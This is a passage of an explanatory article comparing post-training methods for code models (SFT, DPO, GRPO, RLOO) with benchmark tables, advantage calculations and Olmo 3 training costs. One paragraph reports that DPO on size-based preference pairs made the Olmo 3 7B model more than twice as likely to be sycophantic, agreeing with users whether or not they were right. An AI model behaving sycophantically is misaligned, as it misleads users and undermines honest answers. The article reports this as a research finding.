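| None | 77.2 | 74.8 | 77.5 | 77.6 |
| SFT | 83.2 | 66.4 | 79.2 | 77.9 |
| DPO, half of the pairs for speed | 85.5 | 72.2 | 81.9 | 87.6 |
| DPO, correctness pairs only | 87.1 | 71.5 | 87.2 | 84.6 |
| GRPO | 87.5 | 79.2 | 81.4 | 84.0 |
| RLOO | 89.9 | 76.0 | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| DPO, then RLOO | 90.8 | 79.0 | 84.3 | 88.8 |

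Feng and colleagues' main comparison uses the DPO run in which half of the pairs were for speed. That run scored below both reinforcement learning algorithms on Mercury. With correctness pairs only, DPO nearly matched GRPO on Mercury and beat both algorithms on EvalPerf by about five points, or five tasks. The reinforcement learning runs rewarded speed as well as correctness, so none of these comparisons isolates correctness. SFT on the model's own programs helped in this study, unlike in most of the PLUM runs.

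Reinforcement learning improved speed more consistently on Mercury, the harder benchmark. Every run in the table that included it raised the speed score, while SFT and both DPO runs lowered it. A further DPO run raised the score to 76.7, slightly above RLOO's 76.0 but below the roughly 79 that GRPO and the combination of DPO and RLOO reached. SFT and DPO could learn only from solutions that the untrained model had written, and on hard problems its few correct programs were often slow brute-force ones. SFT used the fastest correct program for each problem and still lowered the speed score by more than eight points.

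GRPO and RLOO differ in how they turn rewards into updates. RLOO ("REINFORCE leave-one-out") subtracts the average reward of the other programs for the same problem. GRPO subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose four programs all pass, with rewards of 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.04. RLOO gives the last one an advantage of 0.04, but GRPO gives it 1.73. GRPO would give the same advantage to the only passing program of four, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Small timing errors can therefore affect GRPO as strongly as correctness does. This fits the team's finding that GRPO's programs became less correct late in training, while RLOO better preserved correctness.

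*Afterburner* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2025) found a larger advantage for reinforcement learning when a model revises a program over several rounds to make it more efficient. SFT and DPO soon stopped improving, though DPO was consistently ahead of SFT. With GRPO, the share of correct programs rose from 47% to 62%, and the chance of beating human solutions on a combined time and memory score rose from 31% to 45%.

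However, the three methods used very different training material. The DPO pairs ranked existing solutions only by efficiency, whereas the GRPO reward also increased when the model repaired a failing program and decreased when it broke a working one. The GRPO model also started with SFT on 2,071 answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. Some of its lead on correctness probably comes from these differences.

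### Where DPO stands in 2026

Reinforcement learning with tests has become the main method for improving correctness after SFT. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey and practical guide, recommends moving from SFT to reinforcement learning where tests can verify the result, but says the best way to do so for code is less settled. *Selective Left-Shift* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with new state-of-the-art results in code generation. It also describes work that alternated SFT and reinforcement learning to solve problems that reinforcement learning alone could not. SFT examples can supply solutions that the model never finds by itself.

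Some developers still use DPO as one of several stages in training general-purpose open models, which also write code. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the stages for several of these models. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Apertus 1.5, a Swiss model with 8 billion parameters, goes through reinforcement learning, then DPO, then a final alignment stage.

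Olmo 3's pairs don't depend on running tests. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), in 125,000 of them the chosen answer comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B, on the assumption that the larger model's answer is better. A GPT model judged another 125,000. For code, the first method would work best on tasks that only the larger model can solve. If the larger model solved 90% of a set of tasks and the smaller one 30%, and their errors were independent, 63% of the pairs would be correctly ordered, 34% tied and 3% reversed.

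Training on labels based on model size can also give a model unintended habits. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model was more than twice as likely to be sycophantic, agreeing with users whether or not they were right. Later reinforcement learning did not remove the habit. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less sycophancy than training on the size-based pairs alone.

DPO takes little computing time, which helps explain why developers keep it. *Olmo 3* (2025), the models' technical report, gives the computing time for each stage. An SFT run used 256 graphics processors for 36 hours, or about 9,200 processor-hours. A DPO run used 64 processors for at most 18 hours, or at most about 1,150 processor-hours. The extra reinforcement learning that turned the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model into Olmo 3.1 used 224 processors for 21 days, or about 113,000 processor-hours,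 roughly a hundred times as much as the DPO run. The Olmo team also found that reinforcement learning worked better when it started from the DPO model than from the SFT model.
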